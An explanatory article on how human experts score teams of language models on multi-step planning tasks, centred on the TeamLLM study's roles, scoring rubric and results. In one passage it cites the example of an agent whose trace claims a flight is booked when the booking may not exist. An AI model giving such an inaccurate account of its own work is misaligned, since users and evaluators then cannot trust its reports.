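# Human Expert Ratings of Language-Model Teams on Multi-Step Tasks

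## What is being judged, and by whom

Expert rating is a way to evaluate teams of language models. The models work through a task together, then people with relevant training read the result and score it against written rules. Researchers use the method mostly for open-ended tasks, such as planning or inventing, that have no list of correct answers for a computer to check the work against.

### Models, teams and tasks

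A language model is a program that takes in text and produces a reply by predicting, piece by piece, what should come next. It learned to do this from an enormous amount of human writing. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, points out that a bare model has no lasting memory and cannot act on anything outside the exchange. Engineers turn a model into an "agent" by wrapping it in software that stores notes for later, breaks a goal into smaller pieces and runs tools such as a web browser or a code editor. The software returns the results to the model as new text, and the cycle repeats.

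A model team is a group of several language-model instances that exchange messages and produce a joint answer. Researchers mostly call this a "multi-agent system", and *Beyond Self-Talk* (2025), a survey, describes its purpose as reaching goals beyond what a single agent can do. The members can be different models, or copies of one model in different roles. A role is often little more than a paragraph of instructions placed before the task. For example, one copy may be told to propose ideas and another to look for mistakes.

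The case for dividing a long task among several agents is that it calls for many different skills, and instructions for all of them tend to interfere with each other inside one agent. The drawback, as Qi and colleagues stress, is that mistakes spread. If one agent invents a fact, the others may build on it, and after a few rounds it can be very hard to trace the error to its source.

Tasks for language-model teams often have several steps. In an invented example, an island of 3,000 people will lose its only ferry for the whole of next winter. In step 1, the team lists the problems this will cause. In step 2, it picks the most serious one, and in step 3 it writes a plan for dealing with it. The team consists of three copies of one model, acting as proposer, critic and writer. The writer puts together what the team hands in at the end of each step.

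This task is contextualised because every answer has to fit the scenario's island and winter. It is also multi-step in a fairly strong sense because each answer is the input to the next, so good writing in step 3 cannot make up for a bad choice in step 2. *TeamLLM* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used the same kind of task on a larger scale, with four roles, six steps and fifteen people scoring the answers.

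### The answer, the steps and the trace

A rater is a person who scores answers. Those scores depend heavily on what the rater sees, as the island example shows.

Suppose the team's list in step 1 includes a shortage of medicines and a loss of income from visitors. In step 2 the team picks the loss of income, although hardly anybody visits in winter. In step 3 it produces a polished plan for a winter festival, with a budget and a timetable. A rater who reads only this final answer may well like it.

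A step answer is the system's output at the end of one step, excluding the discussion that led to it. The final answer is the last step answer. A rater who reads all three step answers will see that the list was sound and that the error came at the choice, but won't know why it happened.

For that they need the trace, which is the full record of messages and actions that led to an answer. The island's trace might include a message from the critic pointing out that the pharmacy restocks by ferry, followed by a draft from the writer that leaves this out. That would show that the fault occurred at the writer's step. OpenAI recommends scoring traces in *Trace grading*, a page of its developer documentation, because they give more information about why an agent succeeds or fails than a test that looks only at the agent's inputs and outputs.

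Traces have a weakness too, because an agent's messages can be wrong about what it did. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives the example of a flight booking. The trace may end with a message that the flight is booked, but evaluators need to check whether the reservation exists in the airline's database.

An all-or-nothing judgment of the end result can discard most of what evaluators find. In *Agent-as-a-Judge*, Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues (2024) gave three code-writing systems 55 software tasks with 365 requirements in total, and three expert evaluators checked the results. The systems completed 0, 1 and 1 of the tasks in full, which makes them look equally bad. One system met under 7 percent of the requirements, though, while the other two met about 29 percent. The systems are old by now, but the lesson about scoring doesn't depend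 on their age.

Wang and colleagues describe their scoring as process-oriented, and it does assess a team's answer at each of six steps rather than giving a single mark for a single answer. But every item on the scoring scheme concerns what the team handed in, not how its four roles talked to each other, so a team that held a useless discussion would lose no points if its six answers were good.

### Scores, rankings and choices

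Raters can also express a judgment in different forms. The most detailed is a score from a rubric, a set of written rules for what earns each score. A rubric normally divides quality into dimensions, such as originality, that the rater scores separately within a step. The festival plan might earn 4 out of 5 for practicality and 2 out of 5 for originality, and the rules should make clear what separates a 2 from a 3.

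A ranking orders several answers from best to worst. Raters don't have to decide what a 3 on a scale means, but a ranking doesn't show how much better one answer is than another, or whether any of them are good.

When comparing two answers, the rater only has to pick the better one. Most people find this easy, and it works even for qualities that are hard to put into rules. It becomes laborious when there are many answers, since comparing ten in every possible pairing takes 45 choices. Like a ranking, a choice also doesn't show whether the winner was any good.

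Rubric scores suit multi-step work well because a rater can score each step separately and a researcher can add up the scores afterwards, which is not straightforward with rankings. However, all raters have to use the scale in the same way, and many of the procedures around expert rating exist to make sure they do.

Studies do not always distinguish between these forms. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) traces how later studies used SummEval, a collection of machine-written summaries with human ratings. The original raters looked at five summaries side by side and scored each from 1 to 5. Later researchers testing whether a language model could do the raters' job showed it one or two summaries at a time, and some changed the scale to 1 to 3 or 1 to 100. One of these studies gave no definition of fluency, and another used its own. All of them reported on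 "fluency", but it is not clear that they all measured the same thing.

### Why people do the scoring

Many tests of AI need no raters. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a team of 1,000 agents, one lead and 999 helpers, that wrote a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. The agents wrote the proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. A proof either passes or fails this check, so the size of the team made no difference to the marking. Ordinary programming is similar up to a point, because engineers can run the code and see whether it passes its tests.

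Checking against a known answer is also by far the most common way to test language models. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Of these, 81.3 percent relied at least partly on exact matching, where the model's answer must be identical to the stored one. Only 13.0 percent used human ratings at all, and 1.8 percent used human ratings alone.

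The island task has no stored answer. There are dozens of decent plans and hundreds of poor ones, so someone has to judge whether a plan would work. Anthropic's guide makes the same point about research reports: what counts as comprehensive, or even correct, depends on what the report is for. Multi-step tasks also require judgment of the steps themselves. Wang and colleagues complain that in single-step tests "correct answers may mask underlying flaws", and the remedy is to examine the intermediate steps. Even when the final answer can be checked, those steps rarely have an answer key, so they usually need a judge too.

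Human judgments still can't replace an answer key, because they are slow and expensive to collect and evaluators disagree. The three evaluators in Zhuge and colleagues' study needed an estimated 58 hours for their first round of judgments. Any two of them disagreed on between 10 and 30 percent of the requirements, even though they were judging something fairly concrete, whether a piece of software did what the task demanded.

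The raters' backgrounds also matter, because "expert" can mean a professional with twenty years in the subject or a student who has spent an afternoon practising with the scoring sheet. Chehbouni and colleagues cite interviews with practitioners that found confusion about what expertise raters of machine-written text should have. Wang and colleagues call the fifteen raters in the TeamLLM study "trained human experts", and describe training them to apply the scoring scheme using one scenario and one real model answer. This training should help raters score alike, but it would not teach them to judge whether a plan for a biosecurity emergency is sound.

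Expert raters only score the team's work after the team has finished it without help. They do not correct the team halfway, answer its questions or choose between its drafts, so any merit in the answer comes from the system and its builders' instructions. People sometimes call arrangements like this "human in the loop", but that phrase can cover almost any involvement of a person with an automatic system.

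Studies of people working alongside a model instead measure how well a person performs with the model's help. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), for example, discusses human outcomes such as coding competence, diagnostic reasoning and writing quality.

### Agreement, dependability and validity

The word "reliability" turns up constantly in this field, and it has two meanings that have very little to do with each other.

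Rater agreement is how closely different people score the same work. *SPHERE* (2025), a checklist for designing evaluations, lists it as inter-rater reliability, among ways to check whether an evaluation gives consistent results.

The other, dependability, is how consistently the system itself does acceptable work across repeated runs and new tasks. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, use "reliability" in roughly this way, borrowing from aviation and nuclear engineering. They look at whether an agent gets the same result when it repeats a task, whether it copes with a reworded instruction or a broken tool, whether its stated confidence matches its success, and how much damage it does when it fails. They keep all of this separate from average accuracy because one agent may fail every time on a few known tasks while another with the same average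 fails at random.

Raters can agree closely about a system that isn't dependable. Suppose two raters give the island plan 8 and 9 out of 10. The researchers run the same team on the same scenario again, and the raters give the new plan 3 and 3. The raters agree closely both times, but nobody should rely on the system to plan a winter. Language models vary from run to run, which is why Anthropic recommends several attempts at each task. A system can also produce much the same plan every time while two raters disagree about whether it is any good.

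Neither kind of consistency guarantees validity, which is whether a score measures what it is said to measure. If researchers report a number as "problem-solving ability", the number is valid to the extent that it tracks that ability rather than something that accompanies it, such as length or a confident tone. Chehbouni and colleagues explain the difference between consistency and validity in terms of error. Random error makes scores vary when the same procedure is repeated, so it shows up as inconsistency. Systematic error pushes scores in the same direction every time, so scores can be consistent and still contain it.

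Raters can therefore agree and still be wrong. If two raters are both impressed by long plans, both will give long plans higher scores, and their scores will match. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) counts matching results towards validity only if somebody can explain why the measures should capture the quality in question. In Bean and colleagues' review, only 53.4 percent of the articles offered any evidence that their benchmark measured what it was meant to.

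For open-ended planning, the gap is hard to close because nobody carries out the plans. When the task is to get medicine to an imaginary island in January after the ferry stops running, raters can judge only whether a plan reads like one that would work. Language models have learned from an enormous number of human plans, so they may be better at writing plans that seem workable than plans that would succeed.

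## The TeamLLM study: four roles, six steps, fifteen raters

Wang and colleagues built TeamLLM, a way of organising a team of language models, to test whether four copies of a model, each with its own role, do better at a long planning task than one copy alone. They published one case in full, with the team's answers and two raters' scores for every step, so readers can see what went into a total score.

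### Roles from a theory of human teams

The roles come from Meredith Belbin, who studied teams of managers at Henley Management College in the 1970s. He and his colleagues gave the managers psychometric tests and watched how their teams did in simulated management exercises. According to Belbin's *Teams*, an account of this research by the company that sells his questionnaires, good and bad teams differed more in behaviour than in intellect. Teams of organised, practical people lacked creativity, so the researchers planted an inventive person in each one, which is how the "Plant" role got its name. Teams with no Plant struggled to get started, and in teams with too many, the bad ideas hid the good ones.

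Belbin now lists nine roles, and TeamLLM uses four of them:

- The Co-Ordinator organises the discussion and combines everyone's views into an answer.
- The Plant produces as many creative ideas as possible.
- The Monitor Evaluator checks whether the Plant's ideas are logical.
- The Implementer checks whether they are practical.

Wang and colleagues wanted at least one role from each of Belbin's three groups (social, thinking and action). They added the Monitor Evaluator as a second thinking role, to catch plans that are feasible but contradict themselves. They left out the Specialist, who knows a single field in depth, because the scenarios cover many fields.

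The evidence that a mix of roles helps human teams is thin. Batenburg, van Walbeek and in der Maur (2013), in *Belbin role diversity and team performance*, followed 144 students in 24 teams through a management game. They found no relationship between a team's role diversity and either its financial results or its report grade, although the students' individual study results predicted the grade. Van de Water, Ahaus and Rozier (2008), in *Team roles, team balance and performance*, also found no link between balance and performance in 39 student teams, but they argued that existing measures of "balance" don't capture what Belbin meant by it.

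Some evidence supports the other side. *Testing Belbin's team role theory of effective groups* (Prichard and Stanton, 1999) compared six mixed teams with six teams made up entirely of "Shapers", Belbin's name for forceful people who push a team along. The mixed teams did better. But a team of four Shapers is an extreme case, and twelve teams is a small sample.

Whether Belbin was right about managers doesn't settle whether his roles work for language models. His theory is about people who already behave differently before they join a team, whereas TeamLLM's members are copies of one model that differ mainly in their instructions. A more direct precedent is *LLM Discussion* (2024), which describes an earlier framework with three phases of discussion. Its designers gave each model a different background and personality because models otherwise tend to produce similar ideas, and the groups'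 answers were more original and more detailed than those of single models.

### How the team works through a step

Before the task begins, each copy receives the scenario, a description of its own role and a list of its teammates. The Co-Ordinator then leads a warm-up in which the members introduce themselves and greet each other. The instructions forbid any work on the task during the warm-up. It is unclear what four copies of one model gain from greeting each other, and the study has no condition that removes only the warm-up to test its effect.

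After that, every step has the same three phases. First, the Co-Ordinator passes on the step's instructions. In the discussion, the Plant supplies a draft, and the Monitor Evaluator and the Implementer comment on its logic and feasibility. Finally, the Co-Ordinator combines these contributions into an answer for the step, without explaining how the team reached it.

The software has to give each member the earlier text it needs. Within a step, members need one another's messages so they can criticise the drafts. Across steps, they need at least the agreed answers, because step 5 ranks the solutions from step 3 by the criteria from step 4. The text grows as the team works, and Wang and colleagues think this held back kimi-k2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, whose team gained little in the last step.

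The members also differ in temperature, a setting that controls how varied a model's word choices are. The Plant runs at 0.8, the Co-Ordinator at 0.5 and the two critics at 0.4, while a model working alone runs at 0.6. Some of the Plant's inventiveness may therefore come from its higher temperature rather than its role description.

### From ocean soup to an action plan

The six steps come from Future Problem Solving, a school programme founded by the creativity researcher E. Paul Torrance. It became an academic competition in 1974. According to the programme's *6-Step Problem-Solving Method*, students alternate between producing many ideas and narrowing them down. They research the subject first, whereas the models in the TeamLLM study work from the scenario and their training. The models write their answers in Chinese.

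Scenario FS10, "Ocean Soup", is the one that Wang and colleagues published in full, with answers from a team of four kimi-k2 copies. It takes place in 2035. Jobie Sakai, an environmental chemist, works on one of several floating laboratories that remove microplastics from the sea around Hawaii. Underwater robots collect the particles, and the laboratories turn plastic into diesel for their own use. Water samples still contain a worrying amount of plastic, and collecting such small debris has often done sea life more harm than good.

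In step 1, the team has to identify up to eight challenges. Kimi-k2's team found eight, and both raters accepted all of them. For example, the robots might miss slow-moving eddies, new routes for eco-tourists might send more visitors to fragile reefs, and the laboratories' data systems might be incompatible.

Step 2 is to choose the most important challenge and rewrite it as a question with a time, a place and a purpose. The team asked how to reduce the proportion of microplastics at the bottom of the food chain, so as to restore the flow of energy through the ecosystem and protect endangered species. Its premise was that there may be ten times as much microplastic as plankton. This figure is not in the scenario; the team made it up in step 1 and built the rest of its work on it. The instructions ask for a condition taken from the scenario, but both raters gave this part of the answer the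 full 2 points.

In step 3, the team proposes up to eight solutions to this problem. Its suggestions included tiny sponges that make microplastics clump together, and divers with augmented-reality goggles. It also proposed fitting manta rays with filters that would ferment the plastic into the rays' body oils. Both raters rejected a proposal for satellite scans as a duplicate.

Step 4 requires five criteria for comparing the solutions. The team's criteria were how quickly a solution would reduce the plastic inside plankton, its initial cost, how easily other places could copy it, the risk to endangered species and its carbon footprint over 15 years.

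For step 5, the team ranks the eight solutions on each criterion, from 8 for the best to 1 for the worst, with no ties. The solution with the highest total goes forward. Kimi-k2's team produced this grid:

| Solution | Speed | Cost | Copying | Risk to species | Carbon | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Nanosponges | 8 | 6 | 7 | 7 | 6 | 34 |
| 2. Divers with smart goggles | 6 | 8 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 32 |
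| 3. Bubble curtain and net | 7 | 3 | 6 | 3 | 5 | 24 |
| 4. Satellite scans | 5 | 5 | 8 | 5 | 4 | 27 |
| 5. Coated kelp ropes | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 19 |
| 6. Plastic-digesting algae | 3 | 7 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 26 |
| 7. Filters on manta rays | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| 8. Algae farm on a ferry | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

The column for risk to species has two 5s and no 8, so each rater deducted one of the step's five points. The mistake probably didn't change the outcome, since the nanosponges still win if either 5 becomes an 8.

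The rankings are odder than the mistake. Solutions 7 and 8 come second to last and last on every criterion, so the table looks filled in without much weighing of the ideas. The grid also ranks two tons of engineered particles in the sea as less risky for wildlife than satellite scans that guide drones to the plastic. A marine biologist might well disagree, but the five points are for using the grid correctly, whether or not the rankings are sensible.

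The kelp ropes were the only solution that got full marks for originality from both raters, and they finished sixth. The nanosponges got 0 from one rater and 1 from the other. The team's criteria don't favour original ideas, so originality earned points in step 3 but did not affect which solution the team developed.

Step 6 turns the winner into an action plan. The team's plan has five phases, a budget of at most a million dollars, and a fallback in case more than 15 percent of the robots fail.

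The plan's dates don't fit the scenario, however. The story takes place in 2035, but the research phase ends in October 2025 and full deployment starts in March 2027, so most of the work would already be in the past. Under the plan, microplastics in plankton would also fall by 80 percent by 2028. If that had happened, the problem from step 2 would hardly exist in 2035. The raters scored the plan for six qualities, including relevance, effectiveness and humaneness, but none specifically covered whether it fits the scenario's timeline. Both raters gave it 3 out of 5 for effectiveness. Their totals over all six steps were 116 and 117 out of 186.

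### What the raters had to do

Wang and colleagues tested ten models: GPT-5 and GPT-4o from OpenAI, Claude 4 Opus from Anthropic, Gemini 2.5 Pro from Google, Llama 4 Scout from Meta, kimi-k2, two DeepSeek models and two Qwen models. Each model worked through ten scenarios under three conditions: alone, as a team with roles and as a team without roles. They included the third condition to isolate the effect of the roles. This produced 300 responses, each with six answers, one per step.

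Two of the fifteen raters scored each response independently, and a third reassessed it if their scores did not match well enough. The raters used an Excel sheet, adapted from Future Problem Solving's version, that shows the scoring rules next to each item and adds up the points. The researchers hid the models' names from the raters.

Each response took a rater 25 to 30 minutes to score. Two raters scored each of the 300 responses, so the 600 ratings took about 250 to 300 hours, or six to seven and a half 40-hour weeks for one person. This estimate excludes training and the third raters' time. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of evaluation is hard to scale up, and they hope to automate at least part of it.

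The workload figures in TeamLLM don't quite add up. TeamLLM reports that each rater reviewed "roughly 30 responses", which would give about 450 ratings from fifteen raters, but 600 ratings require an average of 40 each. It also reports 12 scoring sessions in total, with ten responses per rater in a session. One rater per session would produce only 120 ratings, so reaching 600 would take about five, but the paper doesn't give the number. The wording may just be loose, but it leaves unclear who scored what, which matters if some raters are stricter than others.

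In each session, a rater saw ten responses to one scenario, one from each model and all from the same condition. This meant raters had to learn only one scenario at a time, but they judged originality partly by comparing the ten responses with each other. A fairly inventive idea might stand out among answers from models working alone but seem ordinary among answers from teams, so a 2 for originality may reflect slightly different levels of inventiveness in the two conditions. If teams are more inventive, this would tend to make their advantage look smaller than it is.

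### Scores alone and as a team

The averages over ten scenarios, out of 186 points, show gains of very different sizes. These are the results for four of the ten models:

| Model | Alone | As a team | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 130.05 | 142.80 | 12.75 |
| GPT-4o | 105.85 | 128.55 | 22.70 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 118.75 | 127.45 | 8.70 |
| Kimi-k2 | 118.75 | 124.00 | 5.25 |

Seven of the ten models had statistically significant gains. GPT-4o gained the most, and a team of four GPT-4o copies scored only 1.5 points below a single GPT-5.

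Wang and colleagues infer from some models' moderate gains that a model's own ability influences how effective its team is. If so, gains don't simply rise or fall with ability. GPT-4o started well behind GPT-5 and gained nearly twice as much, while kimi-k2 also started behind GPT-5 but gained less than half as much as GPT-5 did.

Wang and colleagues also write that TeamLLM "substantially improves performance", which fairly describes many of the averages but not every scenario. Gemini's team scored lower than Gemini alone on three of the ten scenarios, by 3, 6 and 7 points, and exactly the same on a fourth. On three others it scored 21, 25 and 28 points higher, which accounts for 74 of the 87 points it gained overall. Someone who tried the team on only one scenario could easily conclude that it helps a great deal or that it doesn't help at all.

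The gains were largest in the steps that call for many ideas (steps 1 and 3) and in the action plan. They were small in step 2, where most models already did well alone. In steps 1 and 3, the teams' answers improved mainly in detail and originality. GPT-4o's score for detail in step 1 rose from 6.65 to 10.05 out of 16, and its score for originality rose from 1.85 to 5.5. Those two increases make up almost a third of its total gain.

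Wang and colleagues also used software to measure how much the wording of a model's responses overlapped. Teams generally produced more varied wording, but they did not always score higher for flexibility, the number of categories their ideas fell into. For example, Kimi-k2's seven valid solutions in the microplastics scenario range from sponges to manta rays, but the raters put six of them under "technology" and one under "government and politics".

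Three models did worse as teams than alone in step 3 because the teams left more of the eight solutions blank. Kimi-k2 left an average of 2.4 blank as a team and none alone, Gemini left 2.9 and 0.4, and the "thinking" version of Qwen3 left 1.7 and 0. Each solution can earn up to six points, so kimi-k2's team could have lost as many as 14 points per scenario to blanks, far more than the 5.25 points it gained over the whole task.

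Wang and colleagues call this a "quantity-quality trade-off" because the solutions these teams did hand in scored higher on average for detail and originality. The teams may have dropped their weaker ideas to concentrate on better ones, as the phrase suggests, or the Plant may have proposed eight solutions and the Co-Ordinator lost a few while writing them up. The step answers don't show which happened, but the traces might.

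In Step 5, both DeepSeek models ranked solutions worse as teams than alone, which Wang and colleagues attribute to conflicting lines of reasoning. Llama 4 Scout could hardly do the step under any condition. Of its 30 grids, 24 contained ranking errors, two ignored the required procedure, and four were correct. In one case, it skipped the comparison and gave a 9 on every criterion to a ninth solution that should not have existed.

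Newer models have since superseded all ten. OpenAI (2026) announced in January that it would remove GPT-4o and GPT-5 from ChatGPT on 13 February, about two months before the TeamLLM study came out. The scores therefore show how working in teams affected an older generation of models. A model that already writes detailed and original answers alone may gain less from a Plant.

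## Scoring each step when later steps depend on earlier ones

A rater in the TeamLLM study makes close to 90 small judgments to score one response, and many of them depend on each other. A solution in step 3 earns points only if it addresses the problem from step 2, and the plan in step 6 builds on the solution that won in step 5. Raters therefore need a rule for how much an early mistake should lower the scores for later steps.

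### Rules from a school contest

Wang and colleagues adapted most of their rules from Future Problem Solving, the contest that also supplied the six steps. The contest's *Global Issues* page lists influencer marketing and health security among the topics for 2026–27. Students read a scenario about the future and write their answers to the six steps in a booklet, which evaluators score.

The Kentucky Association for Academic Competition sets out one detailed version of the rules in its *FPS Evaluation Manual* (2021). The manual adapts the international rules for the state, so its point values differ from TeamLLM's. A Kentucky team of four has two hours to fill in its booklet. Teachers, parents and community volunteers can serve as evaluators once they have attended a training clinic.

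KAAC treats scoring mainly as a way to give students feedback, and only secondarily as a way to compare teams. It advises evaluators to write "How would this work?" rather than "Impossible". It accepts that evaluators will see the same booklet differently, and its priority is that each evaluator treats all the booklets in their own set alike. Wang and colleagues use similar rules to measure how much better a model does in a team, and a rule that works well for teaching may not suit that purpose.

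### Torrance's four measures

Steps 1 and 3 call for many ideas. Psychologists call this divergent thinking, as opposed to convergent thinking, which means narrowing many possibilities down to one. For these two steps, Wang and colleagues use four measures from the Torrance Tests of Creative Thinking, which the contest's founder published in 1966:

- Fluency is the number of acceptable ideas.
- Flexibility is the number of different categories that the ideas fall into.
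- Elaboration is the amount of detail.
- Originality is how unusual the ideas are.

Suppose someone is asked for ways to get medicines to an island without a ferry, and answers "a fishing boat, a sailing boat, a rowing boat, carrier pigeons". The answer has four ideas in two categories, with hardly any detail, and one idea is fairly original.

A response in the TeamLLM study can contain up to eight ideas in each of these steps. An acceptable idea earns 1 point for fluency and another for flexibility if it belongs to a new category. Raters then give it 0, 1 or 2 points each for elaboration and originality. Wang and colleagues gave these last two criteria more points because language models produce many ideas so easily that counting them hardly separates a good model from a poor one.

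The scores depend a lot on the detailed scoring rules. For flexibility, raters choose from the contest's list of 20 categories, such as transportation or law and justice. Kimi-k2's team got 2 out of 8 for flexibility in step 3 of the microplastics task, where nearly all its solutions counted as "technology". Each solution in the published example has just one category, but KAAC lets evaluators assign several and encourages them to pick categories the team hasn't used yet. A Kentucky evaluator could have put the divers with smart goggles under "recreation" and the kelp ropes, which were also supposed to make money, under "business and commerce".

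In step 3, a solution gets both points for elaboration if it covers three of the questions who, what, how, why and when. The models' instructions for the step also tell them to cover at least three of these questions, so a model can earn full marks by following them. All seven of kimi-k2's valid solutions earned full marks. Working alone, the "instruct" version of Qwen3 averaged 12.05 out of 16 for elaboration in step 3 but only 4.65 for originality, so a team had much more room to improve on originality. Its team scored 14.35 for elaboration and 8.65 for originality.

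Originality also counts for far more in TeamLLM than in the school contest. It makes up a third of TeamLLM's points in steps 1 and 3. In the contest, KAAC limits it to four points per step, and *FPS Steps*, a summary by the contest's Virginia branch (VAFPS), describes it as a three-point bonus for a rare and creative idea.

### The full rubric

These are the maximum scores for each step:

| Step | Dimensions | Maximum |
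|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify challenges | Fluency 8, flexibility 8, elaboration 16, originality 16 | 48 |
| 2. Choose the underlying problem | Condition 2, action 3, purpose 3, time, place and theme 2, focus 10, importance 10 | 30 |
| 3. Produce solutions | Fluency 8, flexibility 8, elaboration 16, originality 16 | 48 |
| 4. Write criteria | Correct wording 5, relevance 15 | 20 |
| 5. Rank the solutions | Correct use of the grid 5 | 5 |
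| 6. Develop an action plan | Relevance 5, effectiveness 5, use of the criteria 5, impact 5, humaneness 5, development 10 | 35 |
| Total | | 186 |

Some of these points are for form rather than substance. In step 2, the team has to write its problem as a question with a condition from the scenario, a single action and a single purpose. Kimi-k2's team got 1 out of 3 for its purpose, probably because it named two, energy flow and endangered species. It did better on substance, with 6 out of 10 for focus and 8 out of 10 for importance. Both raters gave it 22 out of 30 for the step.

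The criteria in step 4 have to be questions with a superlative, such as which solution is fastest or cheapest. All five of the team's criteria met this requirement. A criterion can also earn up to 3 points for relevance if it is clear, specific and closely connected to the problem. One rater gave the team's criterion about initial cost 0 points for relevance and the other gave it 1, presumably because it would apply to almost any project. KAAC also gives generic criteria fewer points, 2 instead of 5. Anyone choosing between real projects would still want to know the cost, so a low score here doesn't mean that the team was wrong to consider it.

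For step 5, KAAC also gives a zero to any grid that a team has obviously manipulated, for example by giving each solution the same number in every column. The last two rows of kimi-k2's grid look like this, but TeamLLM's raters deducted nothing for them.

### How one judgment limits later scores

In step 3, a solution can earn points for flexibility, elaboration and originality only if raters count it towards fluency. Fluency itself is worth only 8 of the 48 points, but this yes-or-no judgment decides whether a solution can earn up to six points or none. Raters who reject a solution choose one of four reasons: it is blank, it duplicates another solution, it has nothing to do with the problem, or its connection to the problem is unclear.

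Solution 4 in the microplastics task, the satellite scans, lost points on all four measures this way. Both raters marked it as a duplicate, probably of Solution 2, in which unmanned boats map the plastic and guide divers to it. The other seven solutions got full marks for elaboration, so Solution 4 would probably have earned at least three points if the raters had accepted it, and could have earned six.

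This strictness is justified because, if duplicates could still earn points for detail, a model could get a high score by describing one idea eight times at length. But similarity is a matter of degree. Satellites and boats are quite different machines, and another rater might well have accepted both solutions.

The problem statement from step 2 affects even more points. Raters judge every solution in step 3 by whether it addresses that problem, the criteria in step 4 by their relevance to it, and the plan in step 6 partly by its relevance to the problem and how well it solves it. With the impact score, which also depends on step 2, the problem statement affects 78 points in later steps but is itself worth only 30.

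The rater's reading of the problem also carries over to later steps. In step 2, each rater copies the team's proposed action into the score sheet, which shows it again beside the rules for step 6. One of the two raters in the microplastics task copied the phrase "reduce the overwhelming proportion of microplastics at the bottom of the food chain". The other left out everything after "microplastics". A solution that removed plastic far from any plankton would fit the shorter version but not the longer one. The difference in wording had no visible effect in this case, as both raters accepted the same seven solutions.

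The impact score is the clearest case of one weakness counting twice. It is worth up to 5 points in step 6 and measures the plan's positive effect on the scenario, but its levels on the score sheet also refer to the importance of the problem from step 2. The top level is for a plan that addresses a highly important problem, and a problem of average importance belongs one level down. A team that picks a minor problem loses points for importance (worth up to 10) in step 2 and then loses more for impact, however well it plans. KAAC links its scores for significance in step 2 and impact in step 6 in the same way.

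The low score for impact is arguably accurate, because even a brilliant plan for a trivial problem changes very little. But when researchers add the two scores, readers can't tell from the total whether a team made one bad choice or did two things badly.

Other mistakes don't affect later steps, even where one might expect them to. The raters rejected Solution 4, but the team couldn't have known this because the scoring took place afterwards, so the solution stayed in the team's grid and came third. If it had come first, the whole action plan would have been based on an idea that scored zero in step 3, and the published rubric has no rule for that case.

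The scoring also failed to catch the team's invented figure for microplastic and plankton. In step 1, teams have to phrase their challenges with words like "might" or "could", which invites guesses. After step 2, raters compared the team's solutions with the problem as written, and no later item on the score sheet covered whether the premise was true.

In Kentucky, a mistake in a later step can lower the score for an earlier one. If a team's action plan doesn't use the solution that won in the grid, the team gets zero for the grid, even if the grid itself is perfect.

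### Three policies for an early mistake

Raters can score each step on its own terms, carry the mistake forward, or cap the credit for later steps.

Raters who score a step on its own terms accept whatever the earlier steps produced, so solutions that would solve a badly chosen problem still get full marks. Raters who carry a mistake forward lower the scores of later steps to the extent that the mistake makes those steps less useful. A cap limits the scores of later steps, however good the work is, once an earlier step has failed in a specified way.

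KAAC uses all three approaches in one manual. Evaluators score solutions against the problem as the team wrote it. They also score research, creativity and futuristic thinking separately in steps 1, 3 and 6, and ideas the evaluators have rejected still count towards these scores. Mistakes carry forward through the link between significance and impact.

The cap is the "25% rule", which KAAC's *Future Problem Solving Glossary* (2021) defines as a limit on how many solutions can earn credit after a faulty problem statement. In the manual's practice scenario, an Asian beetle is destroying American forests in 2041, and the model answer asks how to "expand control measures" against it. Asking how to "eliminate" the beetle is a critical error because KAAC regards "eliminate" as an absolute verb, one that a solution either achieves completely or fails to achieve. Leaving out the purpose or merely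 restating the whole scenario is also a critical error.

After a critical error, at most 4 of a team's 16 solutions can count, or 2 of 8 in elementary schools, even if all of them would help against the beetle. Three scores for the quality of the problem statement, each normally worth up to 20 points, drop to 1. Three scores for the action plan, normally worth up to 20, 10 and 10, also drop to 1. The manual gives an example of a problem statement without a purpose, and KAAC remarks that adding a purpose could move the booklet from last place to first.

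Losing a contest this way probably teaches students to remember the purpose, but a cap like this is harder to defend for measuring a model team. The difference between "eliminate" and "reduce" might decide a large part of the total, which would then mostly measure whether the model knew the contest's conventions. TeamLLM's published rubric has no such cap and mainly scores each step on its own, with impact as the clearest exception.

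The earlier example of the island without a winter ferry shows how much the policy matters. In this example, each of the three steps is worth 10 points. The team's list of problems earns 8, and its poor choice of problem, lost income from visitors, earns 2. Its winter festival would earn 9 if judged only as a festival plan. The cap in this example limits step 3 to 25 percent of its points if step 2 scores below 3.

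| Policy | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Total out of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score each step on its own terms | 8 | 2 | 9 | 19 |
| Carry the mistake forward | 8 | 2 | 3 | 13 |
| Cap later credit | 8 | 2 | 2.5 | 12.5 |

A rater who carries the mistake forward gives the plan a 3 because a festival might bring in a little money but would do nothing about the shortage of medicines.

Suppose a rival team also earns 8 for its list, then 7 for choosing the shortage of medicines and 3 for a sketchy plan to deliver them. It made no serious early mistake, so its total is 18 under every policy. The festival team beats it by one point if raters score each step on its own terms, but loses by at least five points under the other policies.

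Carrying the mistake forward and capping give almost the same total here, but not if the team partly recovers from the mistake. If the festival plan includes a weekly boat that brings medicines as well as the musicians, a rater who carries the mistake forward might raise the plan's score from 3 to 7, whereas the cap would keep it at 2.5.

The best policy depends on what the researchers want to find out. An engineer who wants to know which step to fix should score each step on its own, since otherwise one bad choice makes every later step look bad too. The islanders would have to live with the plan, so they would care more about the total with the mistake carried forward. A cap is the crudest policy but the easiest to apply consistently, because nobody has to estimate how much damage the mistake did.

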